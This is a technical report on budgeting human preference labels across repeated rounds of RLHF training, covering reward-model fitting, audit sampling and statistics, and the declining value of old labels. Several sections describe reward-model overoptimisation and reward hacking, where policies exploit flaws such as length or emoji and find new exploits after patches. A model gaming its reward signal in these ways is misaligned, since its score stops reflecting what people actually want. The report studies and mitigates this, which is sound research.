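# How to spend a limited budget of human preference labels across rounds of model training

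## How human comparisons train a model, and why repeated rounds dilute them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule. For example, few people could define a helpful answer precisely enough for a computer to check, but most can pick the better of two answers. Developers apply RLHF after a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats it as one part of post-training, the set of techniques that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

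Human judgements cost far more than model responses, because a model can write another thousand responses with a little computing time, while a person has to read and compare them. Developers therefore work with a label budget, which is a fixed number of preference labels, or the money for them, to spread over all the training they plan. A preference label is one judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. In this report, labels come from people unless the text says "AI label".

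### One round of training

The policy, which is the language model being trained, writes two responses to each prompt, and a person chooses between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback on several models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the reader should check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The label records only that choice, so we can't tell from it whether the person chose the answer for the right name, the fuller sentence or the caveat. Distinguishing between such explanations requires many labels on varied responses.

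People cannot judge every response that training generates. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran two million responses through training on at most 60,000 human choices. A second model fills the gap. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

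P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

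For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. Training fits the scores by making repeated small adjustments that reduce the total loss. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a single score has no meaning as a grade.

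Next comes the policy update. A reinforcement learning algorithm has the policy write responses, scores them with the reward model, and makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left at that, the policy could drift anywhere the score leads it, so developers subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues used, the quantity to maximise is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

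Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives that response, and ρ(y|x) is the probability under the starting model. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to give some response, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.23 points. The average of that logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when they behave identically and grows as the policy favours responses the starting model would rarely give. According to Ziegler, one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are still valid.

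### What changes when rounds repeat

One round consists of generating responses, labelling some of them, updating the reward model and updating the policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes a repeated version in which the updated policy generates the next batch of response pairs, and a new reward model trains on some combination of the old batches and the new one. The process is repeated because updating the policy changes the responses it generates. Labels from the first round describe the first policy's responses, so after the update the reward model has to score text that is off-distribution, meaning unlike its training data.

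*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length to illustrate the problem. If the longer response was always better in the labelled data, the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy writes longer and longer answers. Extra length eventually stops helping, but only at lengths beyond any that people labelled, so nothing in the data corrects the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues had seen policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been better.

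A second difficulty is comparing responses that both score highly. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the reward model was less accurate when both responses in a pair scored above a threshold, and that its accuracy fell further as the threshold rose. Training makes such pairs more common because it pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses. Fresh labels are the obvious remedy, though not every task needs them. In Ziegler's experiments, they helped with summaries but made no difference to simple matters of style.

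Developers are also most tempted to cut back on fresh human labels, since a model can supply labels too. In *GRAM-R²* (2025), a reward model labels a new batch of comparisons, a companion model writes a justification for each label, and the results join the existing training set before the reward model trains again. The main hazard, as the paper notes, is that errors in the model's labels carry into later iterations. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) starts with a small set of human-verified comparisons and then selects data at large scale with no further human supervision.

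If a programme starts with 10,000 human labels and adds 40,000 AI labels in every round, the human share is 20% after one round, about 8% after three and about 2% after ten. These figures are invented, but the human share will fall towards zero in any programme that keeps adding AI labels and buys no new human ones.

The human share of training labels matters less than it seems. A planner needs to protect anchoring, the degree to which the training signal still agrees with human judgement on what the current policy produces. Anchoring can fail even when every label is human. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on annotators' choices for Meta's chat characters. One model predicted 72.5% of the choices in its own batch but only 57% in the following month's batch, where guessing would score 50%. The human share of that model's training labels had not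 changed. The prompts may have shifted between batches along with the responses, so changes in the policy may not account for the whole drop.

Training could also stay anchored with a tiny share of human labels if the AI labels agree with people on current responses. That agreement has to be tested, and some evidence suggests that synthetic data cannot fully replace human data. In *SAIL* (2026), a study of image generation, performance dropped sharply in the second iteration when the training mix left out human preference data. Reward scores rose above 90%, while images that should have differed came out alike.

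Old human labels are also a poor measure of anchoring. *West-of-N* (2024) describes reward models trained on equal numbers of human labels and synthetic pairs from the current policy. Further iterations reduced the gains in accuracy on the older human comparisons but made the reward models better at picking the best of the policy's current responses.

### Overoptimisation

When anchoring fails and training continues, the policy's score under the reward model rises while its quality by human judgement falls. This is called overoptimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. People had noticed the effect for years, but measuring it properly would have taken a very large number of human labels.

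Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement by replacing human annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As they optimised against the smaller models, the true score rose to a peak and then fell.

One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed

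R(d) = d(a − b·d)

with a and b depending on the reward model. The first term is the gain from optimising, the second the damage, and the peak lies at d = a/2b. The researchers chose this formula on data up to n = 1,000, and it then held up to n = 60,000. More labels improved the true score, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The KL penalty was a disappointment. It acted much like stopping the training early: the policy travelled less far, but at any given distance it was no better. The authors warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

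For reinforcement learning the fitted curve was R(d) = d(a − b·log d), and Gao and colleagues used it to calculate the expected gain from repeated rounds. If the distance d is split into k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, every stage contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is the single-round score plus b·d·log k. Four rounds instead of one add 1.4 b·d, and eight add 2.1 b·d, so each doubling adds the same amount. These gains are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that a and b stay constant, meaning that each new reward model is as good around the new policy as the first one was around the old. The label budget has to supply enough comparisons to make each new reward model that good.

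*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a developer could avoid repeated rounds by buying one enormous batch of comparisons at the start. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter simulated annotator and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The paper's theory puts the ceiling at about √min(log M, K), where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from a thousand labels to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by around 40%. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, which would make the returns somewhat better but still small. However, all the comparisons came from one fixed model's responses, and the theory assumes that nobody used information about the pairs'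 quality to select them. The result therefore limits the gain from more labels of the same kind, but not from labels collected later, from a policy that has changed, or from carefully chosen labels.

Outside the laboratory, overoptimisation can look like success for a while. Nie and colleagues report that the twelfth version of Meta's chat model beat its comparison model more than 70% of the time according to a reward model, while engagement among real users fell. That version also used far more emoji. Engagement differs from considered human judgement, but it came from people and moved in the opposite direction from the reward model's score.

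### Two kinds of uncertainty and two decisions

A planner who wants to direct labels to where the reward model is weakest needs to know whether the weakness comes from epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Someone who has just moved house does not know how long the walk to the station takes, but will after a few walks. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variation in the thing being predicted. An ice-cream seller with ten years of records may know that 60% of customers choose chocolate over vanilla and still be unable to predict the next customer's choice. More records would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not make that choice easier to predict.

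People often disagree about which response is better. In the Ziegler study, the researchers judged the same sets of four responses and agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, even though they shared an understanding of the task. Random picks would have agreed 25% of the time. A reward model's prediction of 50% is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that people split evenly on a pair, or that the training data contained nothing similar. More labels on similar pairs would improve the prediction only in the second case. Telling the two cases apart requires an additional method, most often training several reward models and treating disagreement among them as a sign that data is lacking.

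The planner must then decide how many labels to buy in each round and which comparisons to have people label. Early programmes set the number with a simple schedule, requesting labels quickly at the start and more slowly later. Choosing the comparisons is a problem in active learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm selects the examples that people label. Active learning is related to experimental design in statistics.

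In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the modern form of learning from preferences to two groups, one led by Akrour and the other by Cheng, that independently introduced it in 2011. Within three years, Wilson, Akrour, Daniel and their co-workers had developed methods for choosing which questions to ask in small problems. Akrour's method, for instance, assumed a reward built from features that the researchers had coded by hand.

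Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games. They trained three reward predictors, drew ten times as many pairs of short video clips as they planned to show people, and chose the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. In tests with simulated labels, this rule performed worse than random choice on some tasks. Collecting labels only at the start did more obvious harm. On Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. They called their selection rule a crude approximation and wrote that they would ideally choose each question by the expected value of the information in its answer, which they left to future work.

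## Setting the target and reserving labels for measurement

A planner can value a label only after deciding what the labels have to achieve. A usable target might be that, in every round, the reward model's preference matches a person's on at least 70% of random comparisons between responses from the current policy. This target specifies which responses count and sets a threshold below which the programme should stop and repair the reward model.

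How often people agree limits how high the target can be. If two people choose the same response on a share A of comparisons, a perfect predictor of the majority view will match a randomly chosen person between A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2 of the time. The lower figure applies when people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper one when they split in the same proportion on every pair. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) cites 63% agreement for Anthropic's early helpfulness data. That puts the ceiling between 63% and about 75%, so a target of 80% on such data would be out of reach. The paper's own two annotators agreed on 80% of helpfulness comparisons and 60% of summaries, but they judged only 50 comparisons per task, so either figure could be off by more than ten points.

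Agreement is also an indirect target. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because developers train the reward model to predict choices but want a better policy. A programme should therefore also have people compare the new policy's responses directly with the previous policy's. If the two policies are about equally good, 400 such comparisons estimate the new policy's win rate to within 4.9 percentage points.

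### What a label costs

The price of a label depends mostly on who reads the responses and how long the reading takes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives a low-end estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison, each taking ten seconds to five minutes. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so a programme on that scale can run short of time before money. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost at $1.30 to $1.55 by dividing the $60,000 or more that a 2022 project paid its crowdworkers by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples it collected, so the figure is old and covers only pay.

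Preference labels cost more when the answers are long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators comparing long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a document. Each comparison took 419 seconds on average, and you can use this figure to convert an hourly rate into a price per label.

Generalist raters in the United States who worked on Google's AI started at $16 an hour, according to The Nation (2025). On 5 December 2026, the median of 3,262 rates advertised on the job board AITraining.jobs was $50 (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*). The site's *The AI Training Rate Card* gave a median of $90 for mathematics and science work open to US residents. In October, recruiters offered condensed-matter physicists $170 and civil rights attorneys up to $400, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay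 Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

| Annotator | Hourly rate | One 419-second comparison | Comparisons for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist rater | $16 | $1.86 | 53,700 |
| Median advertised role | $50 | $5.82 | 17,200 |
| Mathematics or science | $90 | $10.48 | 9,500 |
| Condensed-matter physicist | $170 | $19.79 | 5,100 |
| Civil rights attorney | $400 | $46.56 | 2,100 |

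The conversion is rough, since an attorney may need far longer than seven minutes to compare two pieces of legal advice. It also counts only pay. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech labelling, the recruitment platform charged a fee equal to a third of the annotators' wages. Quotes also vary widely. The median rate for law, medicine and finance was $300 on one platform and $24 on another.

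Some of the labels will be unusable. Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data vendor as costing about $500,000 over six weeks, and expects the buyer to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of quality problems. If a fifth of all labels are discarded, each usable one costs 25% more than its invoice price, so it makes sense to set the budget in usable labels. The examples below assume 20,000 usable labels over five rounds, or about $116,000 at $5.82 each.

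### A fresh random audit set in every round

The team must reserve part of that budget for measurement. After each policy update, it draws prompts at random from those the policy is meant to serve, samples two responses to each from the policy, and asks annotators which response they prefer. Annotators see the responses in random order and without the reward model's scores. These comparisons form the audit set, which the team keeps out of training. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose.

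The audit set has to be fresh because old comparisons can hide a decline. The reward model for Meta's chat characters would still have scored well on its own batch after its accuracy had dropped on the next month's. Reusing a set also inflates the score, because a team that tries ten reward models on the same 400 comparisons and keeps the best one has partly selected for luck. Once a new audit set replaces the old one, the team can add the old labels to the training data, so holding them out only delays their use by a round.

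Comparisons picked for their difficulty cannot be used like a random sample to estimate how often the reward model agrees with people overall. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 comparisons, and the reward model agrees with people on 80% of the 8,000 easy ones and 55% of the 2,000 hard ones, which makes 75% overall. A team that labels only hard comparisons will measure about 55%, and labelling more of them will make the estimate more precise but no closer to 75%. Changes in this measurement between rounds can also mislead. The selection rule picks a different kind of comparison each time the reward model changes, so agreement on the selected comparisons can fall while overall agreement rises.

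### How many audit labels

For a random sample of n labels with agreement p, the 95% interval, a range that would contain the true figure in about 95 of 100 repeated samples, is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 400 labels and 75% agreement, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 4.2 points. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so halving it to 2.1 points takes four times as many labels, or 1,600.

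Detecting a change between two rounds is harder because both measurements contain error. The number of labels needed in each round is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, so the test detects a real fall of this size four times in five. For a fall from 75% to 70%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 labels per round. With 400 labels per round, the team would detect the same fall only about 35% of the time.

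In the example programme, 400 audit labels a round use 10% of the budget and 1,250 use 31%. Few planners will want to use nearly a third of their labels for measurement, but with only a tenth, a five-point fall in agreement will usually go unnoticed. Testing each round against a fixed figure takes fewer labels than testing it against the previous round. With a standard of 75%, the programme needs about 610 labels to detect a drop in agreement to 70%. Comparing an old reward model with a new one takes fewer still, since both can score the same audit set.

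### Weighting labels by their chance of selection

A team can favour hard comparisons and still estimate overall agreement if it chooses them by lottery and records the odds. Let mᵢ be 1 when the reward model and the person agree on comparison i and 0 when they differ, and let qᵢ be the chance that the team selected that comparison for labelling. With N comparisons in the pool, the estimate is

agreement = (1/N) × Σ mᵢ/qᵢ, summed over the labelled comparisons

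The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, from survey statistics, weights each label by the inverse of its comparison's chance of selection. A comparison with a 1% chance of selection represents 100 comparisons like it, so its label counts 100 times.

In the pool above, the team could label 300 of the 2,000 hard comparisons and 100 of the 8,000 easy ones, so each hard comparison has a 15% chance of being labeled and each easy one has a 1.25% chance. Suppose the reward model agrees with people on 165 of the labeled hard comparisons and 80 of the labeled easy ones. The raw agreement rate is 245 out of 400, or 61%. Weighting each label by the inverse of its chance gives 165/0.15 = 1,100 agreements for the hard comparisons and 80/0.0125 = 6,400 for the easy ones. The total is 7,500 out of 10,000, which matches the correct 75%.

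After the correction, the interval on the overall figure is plus or minus 6.4 points, compared with 4.2 for a simple random sample of the same size, because only 100 labels represent four-fifths of the pool. However, the team knows agreement on hard comparisons to within 5.6 points, whereas a random sample would have included only about 80 hard comparisons and given an interval of plus or minus 10.9. Weighting cannot correct for a rule that always takes the top-ranked comparisons, because the others have no chance of being selected and so no labels represent them.

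### Correcting AI judgements with human labels

An AI judge, a language model that picks the better response, can label the whole pool at little cost. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting choice between a noisy estimate from a small human-labelled set and a biased estimate from a large AI-labelled set.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. Let gᵢ be 1 when the reward model agrees with the AI judge on comparison i. The estimate is

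agreement = (average of g over the whole pool) + (average of m − g over the human-labelled sample)

Suppose the reward model agrees with the judge on 82% of 20,000 comparisons, and people label a random 400 of them. On those 400, the reward model agrees with the judge 81% of the time and with people 74% of the time. Measuring against the judge therefore overstates agreement with people by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 82 − 7 = 75%. This estimate is unbiased even if the judge is bad, provided the human sample is random.

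A bad judge does make the estimate less precise, though. If the judge and people choose the same response 85% of the time, the interval in this example is plus or minus 3.8 points, narrower than the 4.3 points from the 400 human labels alone. If they match only 75% of the time, it widens to 4.9, and the team would have done better to ignore the judge. Agreement can be this low in practice. The evaluation judge that Banerjee and colleagues used, a 20-billion-parameter open model, matched their annotators on 66% to 78% of comparisons.

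A later version called PPI++ fixes this by adjusting how much the predictions count, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains. For the average used here, the estimate becomes

agreement = (average of m over the sample) + λ × (average of g over the pool − average of g over the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge. The best value is close to the covariance of m and g divided by the variance of g, and the team can estimate both from the audit set. With the 85% judge, λ is about 0.65 and the interval shrinks to 3.5 points, which would take about 600 human labels without the judge. With the 75% judge, λ is about 0.33 and the 400 labels give the same precision as about 440 without the judge.

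So a good judge saves around 200 labels in this example, worth $1,160 at $5.82 each. Banerjee and colleagues paid one to two cents per synthetic comparison, which covered writing the conversation and taking 32 votes from the labelling model. At that price, judging the pool costs at most $400. A stronger judge would cost more, and the saving depends on how well the judge agrees with people on the current policy's outputs.

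Active statistical inference, from Zrnic and Candès in 2024, adds unequal selection. People label more of the comparisons on which the judge is likely to be wrong, and the estimator weights each correction by its chance of selection:

agreement = (1/N) × [Σ gᵢ over the pool + Σ (mᵢ − gᵢ)/qᵢ over the labelled comparisons]

Having the judge vote repeatedly on each comparison is one way to find the doubtful cases. Suppose its votes are consistent on 8,000 of 10,000 comparisons and split on the other 2,000, and the reward model agrees with its majority vote on 81% of the pool. People label a random 3% of the consistent cases (240) and 8% of the split ones (160). The values of m − g sum to −6 in the first group and −32 in the second. Dividing each sum by its sampling rate gives corrections of −6/0.03 = −200 and −32/0.08 = −400, so the estimate is (8,100 − 600)/10,000, or 75%.

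If the judge differs from people on 5% of the consistent cases and 40% of the wavering ones, the interval is about 3.0 points, compared with 3.4 for the original prediction-powered method on 400 random cases. The advantage disappears if the judge is consistently wrong. Banerjee and colleagues found that their labelling model's votes matched its own majority about 90% of the time, but they caution that this consistency does not show that the model agrees with people.

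### One label or several per comparison

For estimating average agreement, labelling more comparisons once each works better than labelling fewer comparisons several times. A second label on the same comparison reduces the noise from the choice of annotator but gives no information about unlabelled comparisons. With 1,200 labels, 75% average agreement, and annotators who agree with one another 75% of the time, labelling 1,200 comparisons once gives an interval of ±2.5 points, while labelling 400 comparisons three times gives ±3.2 points.

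Repeated labels help the team interpret a fall in the reward model's agreement with human labels. If the policy's two responses become more alike, people will find them harder to tell apart, and this agreement will drop even though the reward model is no worse. A second label on about 200 audit comparisons lets the team check whether agreement between people has also fallen. CH-Wang and colleagues had all their annotators label a shared set of 100 items for a similar purpose.

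Several labels per comparison are also necessary when the target is the majority view rather than one person's choice. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four labels for each comparison, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. The researchers trained on one label chosen at random, to imitate ordinary practice, and evaluated against the majority vote.

There is less evidence on training labels, and some of it comes from other fields. In object detection, *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) found that repeated labels did not always bring a significant advantage but could help when the budget was tight. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) proposes a mix, with one label on some examples and several on others. Without a result specific to preference labels, one label per training comparison is a reasonable default.

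### Slices that need their own minimum

An overall average can hide a large drop in agreement on a small share of prompts. If agreement falls from 75% to 55% in a language that accounts for 4% of prompts, the overall figure falls by only 0.8 points, which is too little for any affordable audit to detect. A random audit set of 400 comparisons would include only about 16 in that language.

Such a slice needs its own minimum number of labels, however small its share of traffic. One hundred labels per round give an interval of ±8.5 points at 75% agreement and would detect that 20-point fall about 86% of the time, but they would miss most small changes. Because the team now labels some slices more heavily than others, it has to weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection when it calculates the overall figure.

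Minimums for eight slices would take 800 labels a round, a fifth of the example budget, so the list has to be short. It should include languages for which the reward model has had few training labels, and topics such as medicine and law, where mistakes are serious and a generalist may prefer the more confident of two wrong answers. Annotators for these topics are also the most expensive, so it makes sense to price their audit labels separately before fixing the total.

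Checking many slices produces false alarms. With ten slices and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, at least one will appear to have deteriorated about 40% of the time when nothing has changed. Labelling a second random batch from the suspect slice before retraining guards against this and takes few labels.

Safety cases (prompts where a bad response could cause serious harm) need a different measure as well as a minimum. In average agreement, preferring the duller of two harmless answers counts as much as preferring dangerous instructions. The team should therefore count how often the reward model scores a harmful response above a safe one. If people find no such case in 300 random safety comparisons, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 comparisons, again with no such case.

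## How fast old labels lose value as the model changes

By the fifth round of the example programme, the team has 4,000 labels on the current policy's responses and 16,000 on responses from earlier policies. If the old labels still improve the reward model as much as new ones would, the timing of the purchases hardly matters, but if they have lost most of their value, the team should have saved money for later rounds. To tell which is the case, the team needs to estimate carry-over, the share of a label's value to the reward model that remains one round later. With a carry-over of 0.5, two labels from the previous round are worth one from this round. The published evidence is indirect, and the two most detailed sources suggest opposite conclusions.

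### Why a correct label goes stale

A person who preferred one of two old responses would probably still prefer it today, but the label is less useful now, partly because the policy no longer writes responses like those. The reward model also has limited capacity, so if it can't match human judgement on every kind of response, it will be most accurate on the kinds with the most labels.

Buying more labels of the old kind does not solve the capacity problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even with unlimited labels on the first policy's responses, the reward model settles on the best fit for those responses, which is generally not the best fit for a later policy's. Their remedy gives each old comparison of responses a and b the weight

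w = [πᵢ(a|x) πᵢ(b|x)] / [π₁(a|x) π₁(b|x)]

where π₁ is the policy that wrote the responses and πᵢ is the current one. If the current policy is twice as likely to write each response, the comparison counts four times. In summarisation experiments with a simulated annotator, the method raised a small policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6% without any new labels.

Most of the gain seems to come from a change to the KL penalty rather than from reweighting old labels. The researchers moved the penalty's reference point from the starting model to the latest policy. In a single-run breakdown, standard training won 59.6% of the time, the moved penalty alone won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the improvement needed no reweighting. The raw weights for old comparisons vary so widely that the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, after which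 a comparison a million times more likely under the current policy counts at most 1.4% more.

Some training signals stay fairly accurate as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge model scored 25,600 answers from a policy in training that it had not seen during calibration. Its stated probabilities of correctness differed from the true rates by about 7 percentage points on average, and its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. However, those tasks had an answer key, and correctness is a more stable target than people's preference between two answers.

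### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

Wolf and colleagues ran the most complete test of what to do with old preference labels. Their prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public set of 52,000 instructions. In each of four rounds, a policy with 410 million parameters generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a simulated annotator with 7 billion parameters labelled them. The researchers then trained a reward model of 70 or 160 million parameters on the labels and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and used the simulated annotator to score the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions.

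They compared three ways of building the reward model's training set. The first used only the latest round's 1,000 labels. The second pooled the labels from every round, which came to 4,000 by the end. The third used 1,000 labels drawn equally from all rounds.

In the first round, the policy's true score rose and then collapsed, turning negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 from the starting model. By the fourth round, all three methods kept the score positive at that distance. Pooling did best, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200, and was already ahead by the second round. Gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth with all three methods.

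The researchers also tried combining old reward models instead of old labels, by averaging either their scores or their parameters. With the 70-million-parameter models, neither did much better than using the latest reward model alone. With the larger models, averaging all the reward models' scores, or taking the lowest, was nearly as good by the fourth round as pooling the labels. A team that can't pool its labels, perhaps because it had to delete the old ones, could combine scores this way, but it would have to run every old reward model throughout policy training.

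### More labels or fresher ones

The pooled reward model performed best, but it also had four times as many labels as the others, so its result does not show that old labels keep their value. The difference in label count may matter more than usual at this scale. Gao's reward models needed about 2,000 labels to do much better than chance, and Wolf had 1,000 per round and 4,000 when pooled, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

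The equal-sized sets are a better test. In the fourth round, the mixed set held about 250 labels from each round, and it did about as well as 1,000 new labels, or slightly better. If carry-over is c, the mixed set is worth

250 × (1 + c + c² + c³)

new labels. With c at 0.5 that comes to 469, so the mixed set should have performed like a new set less than half its size. It did not, which suggests a carry-over close to 1.

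I would expect most programmes to see less, however.

Every round in this experiment restarted the policy from the same base model, so during training each new policy again produced responses like those the earliest labels describe. The annotator never changed, and the instructions always came from the same pool. The comparison is also imprecise, since the version with only new labels had four seeds instead of eight. Because every round had the same number of labels, the experiment can't show whether 2,500 labels in the first round and 500 in each of the others would have worked better or worse than an even split.

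Anthropic ran a similar test with human labels in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons of responses from the project's earliest model, and another on a set of the same size with about 15,000 comparisons from each of three stages of the project. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so replacing some 29,000 of the oldest labels with newer ones helped. Freshness may not be the whole reason, because the later models also wrote better responses and the researchers thought their crowdworkers had probably improved. The researchers did not test a set containing only the newest labels.

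Direct preference optimization trains the policy directly on labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. In one small test of this method, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), policies that reused the same pairs in every round had a lower win rate than policies whose training responses improved between rounds.

### When fresh data does not help

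Fresh data can fix the faults a policy has already exploited but leave others in place. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt to fix a reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons, aimed at known exploits, to the original 30,000 or so. The new reward model was about as accurate on the test set as the old one. When a policy was trained against it, the reward model's score kept climbing while results on a separate evaluation rose and then fell, and most of the exploits the policy used were new.

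Retraining can even increase the reward model's errors, according to *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026). The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and those responses then dominate the next training set. In the paper's small simulation, the reward model trained on only the latest 50 examples, and five new ones arrived at each step, so every example dropped out after ten steps. The policy approached the best solution and then drifted away. This was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true preferences, and a larger one helped substantially.

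Their correction needs no extra labels. In its simplest form, it adds the change in a response's score between the last two versions of the reward model to the policy's objective. A response whose score fell at the last retraining was probably overrated, so the correction reduces the policy's reward for producing it. In a small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the corrected version made a modest gain, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties according to an AI judge. Using a larger reward model and keeping old labels in the training set are simpler precautions, though the second is an inference from the simulation's short memory.

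### Restarting the policy

Each round can continue from the last policy or restart from the base model with the improved reward model. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, restarting was most reliable. When policies overoptimised in the second round and training continued from them, their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Results improved steadily when each round started from a point between the previous round's initial and final policies, but they never matched those from restarting, and the worst runs still did not recover.

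Ackermann and colleagues kept training the same policies across stages, and the win rate rose from stage to stage in most of their tests. Their KL penalty coefficient was 0.05, compared with 0.0001 in Wolf's experiments, so their policies may never have drifted far enough to need correcting. The two coefficients are hard to compare exactly because the reward models had different scales.

Continuing training therefore looks reasonable while people still prefer the new policy to the previous one. Once they no longer do, the team should go back to the base model or to the last policy that passed this test, so it needs to keep those checkpoints. Restarting takes computing time but no labels.

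Meta's chat characters recovered after their twelfth version failed. Nie and colleagues describe a process that starts from the general-purpose Llama 3.1 model. This may have helped, but the team also changed its annotation guidelines and data mix. The team now aims for a reward-model win rate of about 60% over the previous version and treats a rate above 65% as a warning sign.

### How developers collect labels in batches

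Anthropic's 2022 project set the pattern of collecting new labels as the model changed. Its first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, all on responses from the initial model. The second added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons, on responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16. The last batch, of 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, came from policies that the team updated roughly every week for about five weeks. The researchers wanted this batch because the reward model had become unreliable at high scores, where it had few examples. Each time, they added the new labels to the old ones and trained a new reward model and policy. They also gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied.

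*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes collecting more labels partway through training as standard practice, and cites Anthropic's project and Meta's Llama 2 as examples.

Recent reports describe both collecting new labels and reusing many old ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 comparisons, of which about 50,000 came from two existing public datasets. Meta kept buying labels and trained each reward model on every batch collected so far. The table gives the percentage of annotators' choices that each model predicted in late 2024, for conversations the annotators read but did not take part in.

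| Training labels | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| Up to October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
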